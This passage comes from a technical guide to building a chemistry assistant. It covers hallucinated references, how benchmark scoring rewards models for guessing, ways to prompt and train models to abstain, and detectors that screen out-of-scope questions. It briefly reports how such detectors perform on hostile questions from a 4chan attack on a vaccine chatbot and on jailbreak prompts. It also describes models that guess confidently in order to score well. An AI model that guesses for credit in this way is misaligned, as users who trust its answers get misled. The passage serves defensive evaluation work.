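| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| The same with web search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Web search removed most of the invented references. It also halved the unsupported claims from Opus 4.5 but had almost no effect on those from GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. They also found that GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopaedic sources. On medical guidelines, search reduced the share of failed claims from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 85.6% to 29.2% for Opus 4.5.

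A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, even when the whole claim is true, so these rates don't measure the share of false statements. Without search, the models also had to cite papers from memory, and both models are about a year old. Still, a chemist who follows a reference in the assistant's answer expects to find the claim there. An electrolyte assistant that retrieves full papers avoids the problem with PDFs, but it could still cite a real paper for a figure that the paper doesn't contain.

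Errors also build up during a conversation. In the research and medical domains, failure rates rose with each turn. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer to a research question reappeared in later answers, because the model's input includes its own earlier answers. A test set of only single questions would not detect this.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons, one from each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but birthdays follow no such pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such a model will make errors even if its training text contains none.

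Their proof turns the model into a classifier. A pretrained model gives every possible statement a probability, so one can label a statement valid if its probability is above a cutoff and an error if it isn't. Suppose that half of the test statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err_IIV is the rate at which the classifier mislabels statements (IIV stands for "is it valid"). V is the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the training distribution, and it should be small after pretraining. If true and false statements look alike, the classifier does badly, and so the model must generate many errors.

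In a simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is roughly equal to or higher than the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A conductivity reported in only one paper is a similar but less extreme case, because patterns in chemistry help a model estimate it.

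Later training is supposed to correct these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models hinders this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has probability p of being right scores p points on average, which is more than zero even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and models, so they favour models that guess.

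The 2025 version of the paper examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking guide suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. Over half of the answers that the newer model gave were still wrong.

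The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for errors in each question, in the main benchmarks rather than in separate tests of hallucination. Artificial Analysis's overall index, a prominent ranking, has moved in this direction. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%.

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises a commercial objection to declining, arguing that people would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. That may be true of a general chatbot, but the objection is weaker for a scientific assistant, whose users can lose weeks to a wrong answer.

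Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the right penalty depends on the use, so no single value suits everyone. They also acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how bad an error is. If the true concentration is 2.0%, a chemist would mind an answer of 2.1% much less than one of 20%.

A bigger gap is that the survey shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much this changes models. Measuring the effect would require training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing the results. Scoring incentives also can't explain every failure. If GPT-5.2 cites a paper it could not open, the cause is partly a lack of access to the text.

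### Asking for more caution

A more detailed instruction helps. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. In it, they told the model not to guess when there is too little evidence, to question wrong assumptions, and to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. They also included the date when the model's knowledge ends. The prompt raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them much more likely to refuse questions they should have answered. The researchers doubt that it improves the models' underlying ability to reason about uncertainty.

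Telling a model exactly how cautious to be is less reliable. Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model how much credit it would get for abstaining, which is equivalent to setting a penalty for errors. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, where a model should answer only if it is more than 75% or 90% sure, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score also means that more than 25% of the answers they gave were wrong at the lower penalty, and more than 10% at the higher one.

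Telling a model to "answer only if you are 90% sure" reduces the number of wrong answers, but does not reliably make 90% of the answers it gives correct.

### Training models to abstain

One way to train a model to decline is to find questions it keeps getting wrong and train it to answer them with "I don't know". Another is to show it pairs of responses and train it to prefer an admission of ignorance to a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and receives a reward for each, a wrong answer has to earn less than declining. Otherwise the model learns to guess, as it would from a benchmark.

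The Tülu 3 models give some idea of the effect because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows each copy's average recall on AbstentionBench. None of the stages focused only on abstention.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only (Llama 3.1) | 44% | 49% |
| Training on example responses | 43% | 57% |
| Training on preferences | 53% | 67% |
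| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 51% | 66% |

Preference training helped most. The last stage rewarded models for solving mathematics problems correctly and following instructions that a program can check. It lowered the score by one or two points, which is within the judge's margin of error. Some of the overall gain may come from training data that included questions of the same kind as one of the benchmark's datasets. But recall got worse on questions with missing context, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few of them. A model trained to admit that nobody knows an answer may therefore still not notice when a question leaves out a necessary detail, such as a temperature.

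Further training on a specialist subject can also make a model hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Anyone who trains a model on electrolyte papers should therefore measure its abstention rate before and after training.

A model that abstains also withholds some answers that would have been right. In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues measured this for a method that needs no training, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. In all four models, this reduced the number of errors but also the number of right answers.

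The AA-Omniscience figures suggest how much guessing could raise both accuracy and wrong answers in current models. If Gemini 4 Carbon had guessed on the 37% of questions that it did not fully answer, and had been right on a quarter of them, its accuracy would have risen from 59% to 68%, the same as Fable's. However, its wrong answers would have risen from 5% to about 32%.

### What to leave to the model

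The electrolyte assistant's prompt should include an instruction to decline. The instruction should give the date when the collection closed, and tell the model to question unfamiliar names and to say so when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. With a good current model, that may be enough for most questions about the future or well-known unsolved problems. It should also help with the new paper, if the question makes clear that the paper is recent.

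The instruction won't keep the assistant within its scope, because nothing makes a model decline the dose question if it can answer it. To exclude medicine, the builder has to name it as off-limits in the prompt or block the question with a gate.

Obscure compounds and exact figures need a separate check because models tend to guess at them. Retrieval helps a great deal with facts that are easy to look up, and Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reaches 95.1% on SimpleQA. References still need a separate check, because their results also show that a model with search often cites a paper that doesn't support its claim.

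The builder can measure the instruction's effect by running the 600 test questions with and without it. The most useful comparison is between the invented additives and their real but obscure partners. If the assistant declines 45 of the 50 invented ones but also 20 of the 50 real ones, it is partly rejecting unfamiliar names. A chemist should also read a sample of the responses, since an automatic judge may count a heavily qualified guess as an abstention.

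## Screening questions by their distance from known material

The builder can keep out questions like the one about ibuprofen by adding a gate that measures how far each question is from the assistant's subject. The gate uses only the question, so it can run before the system retrieves or writes anything.

### From a question to a decision

The gate relies on an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used one that produces 768 numbers for each text. Screening then takes four steps:

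1. Embed every item in the reference set and store the results. This happens once.
2. Embed the new question with the same model.
3. Measure its distance from the stored embeddings. This distance is the OOD score.
4. Stop the question if the score is above a threshold.

A common first choice of threshold is the value that lets 95% of in-scope questions through. If the builder holds back 200 in-scope questions from the reference set, ten will score above it. This method needs no OOD questions, but it doesn't show how many OOD questions will get through.

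The held-back items should be questions even if the reference set consists of passages from papers. Questions are shorter than passages and have a different form, so a good question about vinylene carbonate may be further from the passages than the passages are from each other. A threshold based on held-back passages could then reject it.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The simplest score is the distance to the kth-nearest item in the reference set. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first scale every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters:

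z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Here φ(x) is the embedding of text x and ‖φ(x)‖ is its length. The score is then

r(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the kth-closest reference embedding.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, so it is an arrow from the centre of a circle to its edge. Five reference questions lie at 0°, 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°. Two arrows separated by an angle θ have tips 2 sin(θ/2) apart. With k = 3, a new question at 25° has its third-nearest neighbour 15° away and scores 0.26. A question at 90° has its third-nearest neighbour 70° away and scores 1.15.

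Setting k above 1 protects against stray items. If one review in the collection compares lithium salts with sodium salts, the sodium question may have one very close neighbour but is less likely to have many. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 with 50,000 training images, while Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used k = 3.

### Mahalanobis distance

Another approach summarises the reference set by its centre and shape. The Mahalanobis distance of a question with embedding x is

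d(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the reference embeddings. Σ is their covariance, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. (Strictly speaking, d is the square of the distance, but it ranks questions in the same order.)

If the numbers vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance d is the sum of the squared differences from the mean, each divided by the variance in that direction. Suppose a reference set has mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 1. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but their values of d are 4/4 = 1 and 4/1 = 4. The second point is more unusual because the reference questions vary less in that direction. Leverage, which chemists use for the applicability domain, is almost the same measure. With n training chemicals and a covariance that divides by n, it equals (1 + d)/n.

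The formula works best if the reference set forms a single cluster. Suppose half of the reference questions are about salts and lie around (−5, 0), and half are about additives and lie around (5, 0). The mean is (0, 0), so a question there would get the lowest possible score even though no reference question is near it. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) found in *RAINPROOF* that the single-cluster assumption was false for systems that generate text.

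One solution is to calculate a separate mean for each topic and use the smallest distance. Another is to use nearest neighbours, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests on images, with both methods accepting 95% of in-distribution images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of OOD images on average, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five OOD sets and much worse on the other two, so both are worth trying.

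### Subtracting the background

Mahalanobis distance has trouble detecting near OOD questions because it adds up so many dimensions. If the reference embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution in 768 dimensions, in-distribution questions have an average distance of 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A sodium question that differs from the lithium questions in only a few dimensions might add 30 to its total, which is less than the ordinary variation between questions.

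Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in image embeddings. The OOD images stood out in 120 dimensions, but the other dimensions contributed so much to the total that they obscured the difference. The proposed fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance:

relative distance = distance to the reference − distance to the background

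The two terms cancel in dimensions where the reference and the background look alike. In the 2021 paper, the reference was the closest class, and the background was the whole training set without its class labels. Ren, Luo and colleagues later adapted the method to text generation, using broad background text. For the electrolyte assistant, the background could be a large sample of questions from many fields.

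To continue the example, suppose that the background has mean (3, 3) and variances 9 and 9.

| Question at | Distance to the reference | Distance to the background | Relative distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4/4 + 0/1 = 1 | 1/9 + 9/9 = 1.11 | −0.11 | In distribution |
| (2, 2) | 4/4 + 4/1 = 5 | 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22 | 4.78 | OOD |
| (−2, −2) | 4/4 + 4/1 = 5 | 25/9 + 25/9 = 5.56 | −0.56 | In distribution |

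The decisions use a cutoff of 3, roughly where the two bell-shaped distributions have equal density. Zero is not the natural cutoff because the background is more spread out than the reference.

The point (−2, −2) is as far from the reference as (2, 2), yet it gets the lowest score of the three because it is also unusual for the background. A garbled question might therefore pass the screen. The builder can guard against this by also setting a generous limit on the plain distance.

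The gain from subtracting the background can be large. CLINC is a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of them out of scope. With embeddings from BERT, a language model not trained on this task, switching from the plain to the relative distance raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After further training on the in-scope classes, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. The relative distance therefore seems most useful with an off-the-shelf embedding model, which is what many builders have. Even with such a model, it doesn't always give a good detector. On a genomics benchmark, it raised AUROC only from 0.485 to 0.604.

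### A detector for a knowledge base

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues designed their detector for retrieval systems. It first applies principal component analysis to the embeddings of the documents in the knowledge base to find the directions, or components, along which the embeddings vary most. In an electrolyte collection, one component might run from papers on salts to papers on solvents.

The researchers kept the 200 components with the most variance, then chose m of them in one of two ways. The first was to take the top m by variance. The second was to use a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, to find the m components that best separated in-scope from OOD questions in labelled training data. Projecting a new question onto the chosen components reduces its 768 numbers to m.

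Variance can be a poor guide to which components matter. Papers in a lithium collection hardly differ in whether they are about lithium, so a component that separates lithium from sodium might have little variance. The COVID-19 results fit this explanation. One of the detector's rules worked best with 15 components chosen by t-test, only four of which were among the top 15 by variance. The t-test raised that rule's accuracy from 94.2% to 98.5%. But across all the domains tested, the same rule did slightly worse with the t-test than with variance.

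The simplest way to classify a projected question is to draw a shape around it and give it the majority label of the training questions inside. If the shape is empty, the question counts as OOD. The shape can be a ball, a cube, or a box with a different width in each direction. Unlike the distance scores above, this method needs examples of OOD questions.

The researchers also trained three standard classifiers on the projected questions: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture model. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A Gaussian mixture model represents the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters.

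The main experiment used the 16 domains, which include COVID-19 vaccines, substance use, astronomy, chess and law. Half of the questions were OOD, so a detector that always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time. The times in the table are in microseconds.

| Method | Numbers used per question | Mean accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rule, components by variance | 7 | 90.9% | 18 |
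| Ball rule, components by t-test | 13 | 90.1% | 18 |
| Support vector machine, components by t-test | 136 | 95.4% | 26 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 768 | 93.0% | 684 |
| Nearest neighbours | 768 | 95.2% | 27 |
| ODIN, based on a classifier's confidence | 768 | 95.7% | 5 |

The support vector machine's accuracy ranged from 91.6% on law to 98.5% on cooking, with 97.5% on astronomy. These accuracies are high, but most of the OOD questions were probably far OOD. The compact detectors did no better than ordinary nearest neighbours, and the ball rule saved only about ten millionths of a second. The saving would grow with the reference set, because a simple nearest-neighbour search compares the question with every stored item.

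All of these methods are far faster than asking a language model to judge each question, which took 3.2 seconds with GPT-4o. The local times exclude the embedding step, but a system that retrieves passages by embedding has to perform that step anyway.

The researchers also argue that people can interpret individual components. One, for example, mostly reflected questions about who is eligible for a vaccine. Others are harder to interpret, such as one whose highest-scoring questions included "How many vaccines are there?" and "Are some religions false?"

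### Results on hostile questions

With a support vector machine and components chosen by variance, the detector's accuracy fell from 98.5% on the clean COVID-19 data to 59.7% on 201 questions from the 4chan attack against the vaccine chatbot.

The OOD training questions also differed between these two tests. They came from other domains for the clean test and were hostile questions written by GPT-4o for the attack. This change probably doesn't explain the fall, because in a separate test on 4chan questions, the same kind of classifier was right 74% of the time after training on the other domains and 80% after training on the GPT-4o questions.

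A second experiment tested four detectors on the balanced set of 300 COVID-19 and 4chan questions. The table shows the results. GPT-4o's prompt contained the full lists of in-scope and synthetic hostile questions.

| Detector | In-scope questions passed, of 150 | OOD questions stopped, of 150 | Total correct, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture model | 134 | 48 | 182 |
| Support vector machine | 107 | 57 | 164 |
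| Ball rule | 73 | 98 | 171 |
| GPT-4o | 126 | 89 | 215 |

The researchers chose the Gaussian mixture model for their main comparison because it had the best total of their own methods. It still passed two-thirds of the OOD questions, and a method that passed every question would have had a total of 150. They also chose GPT-4o's prompt based on its results on these questions, so both totals are probably a little too high.

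The ball rule rejected more OOD questions than GPT-4o did, but it also rejected over half of the in-scope ones, probably because it fitted its training questions so closely. The best radius was 0.22 with OOD examples from other domains, but as little as 0.01 with synthetic attacks. At 0.01, a question could pass only if it lay extremely close to a training question, so the rule would also reject a chemist's normal question if it were phrased in a new way.

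Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues present the detector as a cheap check to run on every question, though they accept that GPT-4o catches more. That trade-off made more sense when a model's judgement took seconds and cost a noticeable amount. Models are now much cheaper, so an assistant with modest traffic could run the distance check first and have a small language model judge the borderline cases.

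### Less relevant but not clearly less correct

The same study tested whether OOD questions lead to worse answers. A retrieval system based on GPT-4o answered the 300 COVID-19 questions, and one based on GPT-3.5 answered a smaller set on substance use. People then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and correctness.

| | In-scope questions | OOD questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, relevance | 4.71 | 4.37 | 0.00004 |
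| COVID-19, correctness | 4.43 | 4.38 | 0.57 |
| Substance use, relevance | 3.03 | 2.31 | 0.001 |
| Substance use, correctness | 4.33 | 4.09 | 0.064 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were the same. Answers to OOD questions were less relevant in both domains. Chance could easily explain the difference in correctness for COVID-19, and it is a less plausible but still possible explanation for substance use.

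This is direct evidence that a model can be competent on questions outside its knowledge base. The answers to these questions were about as accurate as usual, presumably because GPT-4o's training covered a great deal that isn't in a vaccine chatbot's documents. The main harm was that answers did not address the question. For example, if asked which salt conducts best in a sodium battery, the electrolyte assistant might accurately describe lithium salts instead.

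There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The prompts told the model to play a character who never refuses or to make an educated guess, so a normal assistant might behave differently. When a language model judged correctness, it was given only the answer, so it could give full marks to a true statement about the wrong subject. Some of these automatic ratings were still lower for OOD questions. For substance use with GPT-4o as the generator, average correctness was 4.84 for in-scope questions and 4.41 for OOD questions, a significant difference.

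The Gaussian mixture model's mistakes were also less serious than its totals suggest, because it tended to miss the OOD questions that the system could handle. Human raters scored the answers to the 102 OOD questions it let through as more relevant (4.54) than the answers to the 48 it stopped (4.04).

### How averaging hides an unusual word

All of these methods use a single embedding for the whole question. Language models produce one embedding for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and a common way to combine them is to average them. If "lithium" changes to "sodium" in a twelve-word question and the other token embeddings stay the same, the average moves by only a twelfth of the difference between the two words' embeddings. In practice, the other embeddings also shift a little, because each depends on its context.

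Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with texts of two tokens. Every in-distribution text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text have an average close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them, although their tokens are completely different.

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. Each weight is

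aₛ = exp(β wᵀzₛ) / Σₜ exp(β wᵀzₜ)

where zₛ is the embedding of token s, w is a direction that the method learns, and β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along w. The sum runs over all the tokens in the text. AP-OOD pools all the reference texts in the same way, then measures the squared difference between the new text and the reference along w:

d² = (wᵀz̄ − wᵀμ)²

Here z̄ is the weighted average for the new text and μ is the one for the reference set. AP-OOD repeats this for many directions and adds up the results.

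In the two-token example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. For an in-distribution text, wᵀz is 2 for one token and −2 for the other. The weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled value is 1.93. The reference set has the same pooled value, so the distance is 0. For an OOD text, wᵀz is 0 for both tokens, so the pooled value is 0 and the distance is 1.93² = 3.7. With β = 0 all the weights are equal, and with as many directions as dimensions the method becomes ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

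AP-OOD can learn its directions from in-distribution texts alone, by making the distances of those texts small. Setting a direction to w = 0 would do this trivially, so the training objective also penalizes short directions. The method can also train on OOD texts if some are available, and its accuracy rises with the number of them.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a news summariser trained on BBC articles and on an English-to-French translator. The table gives FPR95, the percentage of OOD texts wrongly accepted when 95% of in-distribution texts are accepted, averaged over several OOD collections. Deep SVDD is a neural network trained to map in-distribution texts into a small region, and perplexity is higher when the model assigns its own output a lower probability.

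| Method | Articles to summarise | Sentences to translate | Translations produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 39.7 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 60.6 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| Deep SVDD | 27.8 | 83.1 | 85.7 |
| Perplexity | – | – | 77.1 |
| AP-OOD | 4.7 | 75.3 | 70.4 |

On summarisation, AP-OOD reached an AUROC of 0.97 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, compared with 0.69 for Mahalanobis distance. These articles are a near-OOD case that most scores detect poorly. On translation, AP-OOD was also the best on average, but it still accepted at least 70% of the OOD texts. Some of the translation sets may be too similar to the training data. Every method accepted at least 85% of one set of news sentences.

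Screening questions may be more like translation than summarisation in one respect, because a question is usually only a sentence or two, while a news article has many more tokens to examine. AP-OOD also needs token embeddings, so it can't be used with models that return only text, and the experiments used 100,000 in-distribution texts to learn the directions. Hofmann and colleagues leave its use with large language models to future work. It is therefore a promising option for a builder with an open-weight model and many logged questions, but not yet a standard one.

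### When the score measures length

A high AUROC may reflect the length of the texts rather than their subject. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several OOD scores on short texts with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model. One score combines how spread out a text's token representations are with how much they drift between the model's layers. It separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but the spam messages were on average more than twice as long. When Saghir compared messages of similar length, AUROC fell to 0.530, barely above chance.

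That score doesn't measure distance from a reference set. A score based on embedding distances fell less on the same messages, from 0.890 to 0.828, but on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards, it fell from 0.839 to 0.626. Matching by length also discards many texts, so the lower figures apply only to lengths that occur in both groups.

An electrolyte test set could easily have this flaw. If the in-scope questions come from user logs and the sodium questions come from a forum where people write whole paragraphs, a detector could score very well just by picking out long questions. It would then reject a question about a lithium salt from a chemist who first describes an experiment in detail.

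### When OOD questions look more normal

An AUROC below 0.5 means that OOD items tend to score lower than in-distribution ones. Saghir found this on several collections even after matching for length. For hate speech, a Mahalanobis distance based on nine measurements of the model's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.444. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine measurements, so they did contain useful information.

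The explanation comes from splitting a group's average distance into two parts:

average d = (ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + tr(PC)

Suppose the reference set has mean μ and inverse covariance P, and a group of questions has mean ν and covariance C. The group's average squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference set is (ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + tr(PC), where tr(PC) is the sum of the diagonal entries of PC. The first term is the squared distance from the group's centre to the reference centre, and the second measures how spread out the group is around its own centre.

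The earlier reference set has mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 1. For in-distribution questions, the centre term is 0 and the spread term is 4/4 + 1/1 = 2, so the average is 2. A group of OOD questions with mean (1, 0) and variances 1 and 0.25 has a centre term of 1/4 = 0.25 and a spread term of 1/4 + 0.25/1 = 0.5, so its average is 0.75. The OOD questions are therefore much closer to the reference mean on average than the in-distribution questions are, even though the OOD group has a different centre.

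The same thing happened with hate speech. Its centre was further from the reference than that of ordinary tweets, which added 0.4 to the average distance, but its tighter clustering subtracted 2.1. A test author could produce this effect by accident by writing fifty sodium questions from one template. These would form a tight cluster, while genuine lithium questions range over salts, solvents, additives and test methods.

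The identity concerns averages, whereas AUROC depends on comparisons between individual items, so spread alone does not determine AUROC. Saghir tested this by expanding or shrinking each OOD group around its own centre until its spread matched that of the in-distribution group. AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam, where the wide spread had been helping, so there is no general correction.

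Reversals were also far from universal. In ten further evaluations, five distance scores were clearly better than chance, five were inconclusive and none was clearly reversed. Saghir also applied nearest-neighbour distance to ordinary embeddings from the same model, with results that depended heavily on the kind of difference:

| In-distribution texts | OOD texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| World news | Sports news | 0.904 |
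| Some kinds of customer question to a bank | Other kinds of customer question to a bank | 0.573 |
| Non-toxic chatbot conversations | Toxic chatbot conversations | 0.302 |

The banking questions are probably the best guide to the sodium question, since both groups come from one field and share much of its vocabulary. A larger model, or one trained specifically to produce embeddings, might do better. But the result suggests that accuracy above 90% on questions from unrelated domains is weak evidence of similar accuracy on questions from adjacent subfields.

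### Checks before relying on a distance

The builder can check for these problems with the labelled test questions and a few hours of work.

| Check | What to do | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Sort the questions into bands of similar length, take equal numbers of in-scope and OOD questions from each band, and recalculate AUROC | AUROC drops sharply, or length alone separates the groups |
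| Direction | Decide in advance that higher means OOD, then calculate AUROC separately for each group of OOD questions | Any group is below 0.5 |
| Centre and spread | Calculate both terms for each group | A group has a much smaller spread term than the in-scope questions |
| Wording | Reword in-scope questions so that they share few words with the originals | The gate stops many of them |
| Information in the embedding | Train a simple classifier on some of the labelled questions and test it on the rest | The classifier works and the distance doesn't |
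| Competence | Switch off the gate and grade the answers to the questions it would have stopped | Those answers are as good as the others |

Separate AUROC values matter because a combined value can hide a group of questions that the gate ranks backwards. Suppose the AUROC is 1.0 on the 50 questions from remote fields, 0.7 on the 100 from adjacent subfields and 0.45 on the 75 borderline rewrites. The combined AUROC is 0.68, which looks mediocre but usable, even though the gate does slightly worse than chance on the rewrites.

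Reversing the score for a group that comes out below 0.5 uses the test labels to design the detector, so the builder needs to confirm the change on a fresh set of questions. The reversal may also make other groups worse. If a simple classifier does well where the distance fails, the embedding contains the necessary information, and training on labelled near OOD questions is the better solution. If the classifier fails too, the builder needs a different embedding model.

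Checking how well the model answers both rejected and accepted questions can show that the screening is doing harm. Darrin and colleagues found that OOD detectors may remove inputs that a model handles well, such as sentences it translates correctly, and keep inputs that it handles badly.

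## Screening questions with the model's own internal signals

A distance screen compares texts, so it doesn't measure what the answering model knows. The model's own probabilities and internal activity may be more informative, and a program can read some of them before the model writes anything. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) separate uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about a particular answer. A gate runs before the model answers, so it can use only uncertainty about the question.

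### The likelihood ratio

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole text. Flagging texts with a low likelihood as OOD can fail completely. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, treated posts from online discussion groups as in distribution and snippets of film reviews as OOD. Raw likelihood from the open-weight model Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that the review had the higher likelihood in about 99% of review-post pairs. The posts were much longer, and each extra token multiplies the likelihood by another number below 1.

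The remedy is to compare two versions of the model: the base model, which has had only general training, and a copy with further training (fine-tuning) on in-distribution text. The OOD score is

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of texts like the reference set, so those texts have a small ratio. Both versions of the model score the same text, so much of the effect of length cancels out. On the film reviews, AUROC rose to 1.000. The table illustrates this with invented figures, where every token in a text has the same probability.

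| | In-scope text, 100 tokens | OOD text, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token, base model | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Probability of each token, fine-tuned model | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood, fine-tuned model | About 10⁻⁵² | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ratio | About 10⁻¹⁸ | 58 |

The OOD text has a far higher raw likelihood, but the ratio ranks the two correctly. Length still matters somewhat, because a short question provides less evidence. An in-scope question of only ten tokens, with the same token probabilities, would have a ratio of 0.017, much closer to that of the OOD text.

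Theory also supports using a ratio. If the distribution of OOD texts were known, dividing its density by the in-distribution density would give the best possible test. Nobody knows that distribution, so the method uses the base model, a model of language in general, in its place, much as the relative Mahalanobis distance uses background text. This substitute works poorly when OOD texts don't look like ordinary language. On spam text messages, which often contain deliberate misspellings, raw likelihood scored 0.960 and the ratio only 0.866.

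### A medical model and PubMedQA

Because questions are short, Zhang and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model write an answer and applied the ratio to it. A model fine-tuned on a narrow subject can give odd answers outside it. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, a mathematics model calculated that 30 states are 60% of 50 and gave "30" as its final answer.

The table uses q for the question and a for the answer. It gives the AUROC of the four possible scores for a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medicine. The in-distribution questions came from PubMedQA (biomedical research), and the OOD questions came from SQuAD 2.0 (encyclopaedia passages), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks).

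| Score | Formula | SQuAD 2.0 | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | p_base(q) / p_tuned(q) | 0.902 | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| Answer | p_base(a) / p_tuned(a) | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.861 |
| Question and answer together | p_base(q, a) / p_tuned(q, a) | 0.897 | 0.907 | 1.000 |
| Answer, given the question | p_base(a given q) / p_tuned(a given q) | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.247 |

The question score, the only one a gate can use, had the best AUROC on all three pairs. But the answer score had a better FPR95 on SQuAD 2.0 (0.37 against 0.43) and BoolQ (0.38 against 0.40).

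The best score was different in other subjects. For a law model, the answer score did best, with 0.908 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.888 on BoolQ, while the question score got 0.246 and 0.387, so it ranked the questions backwards. For a mathematics model tested on competition problems, the score for the answer given the question did best on those two sets, at 0.739 and 0.751, and the question score again ranked the questions backwards. A builder therefore can't assume that the medical result will hold for electrolytes.

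These experiments used small models that are now several generations old, and most later detectors use internal activity instead of probabilities. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) also screens questions for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains only small matrices added to the model. The detector collects vectors from these matrices for in-scope questions, draws boxes around clusters of them, and rejects any question that falls outside every box. In a test with medical exam questions, it rejected more OOD questions than competing methods while still accepting most paraphrases of in-scope ones. *AP-OOD*, by Hofmann and colleagues, uses token embeddings. The 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues lists the likelihood ratio as one of several approaches.

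The ratio is still worth trying if a fine-tuned model already exists. An electrolyte assistant that relies on retrieval probably has no fine-tuned copy, so the builder would have to make one just for the gate. Fine-tuning on lithium papers might also make text about sodium batteries more likely, and the ratio would then miss the sodium question.

### A probe on a hidden layer

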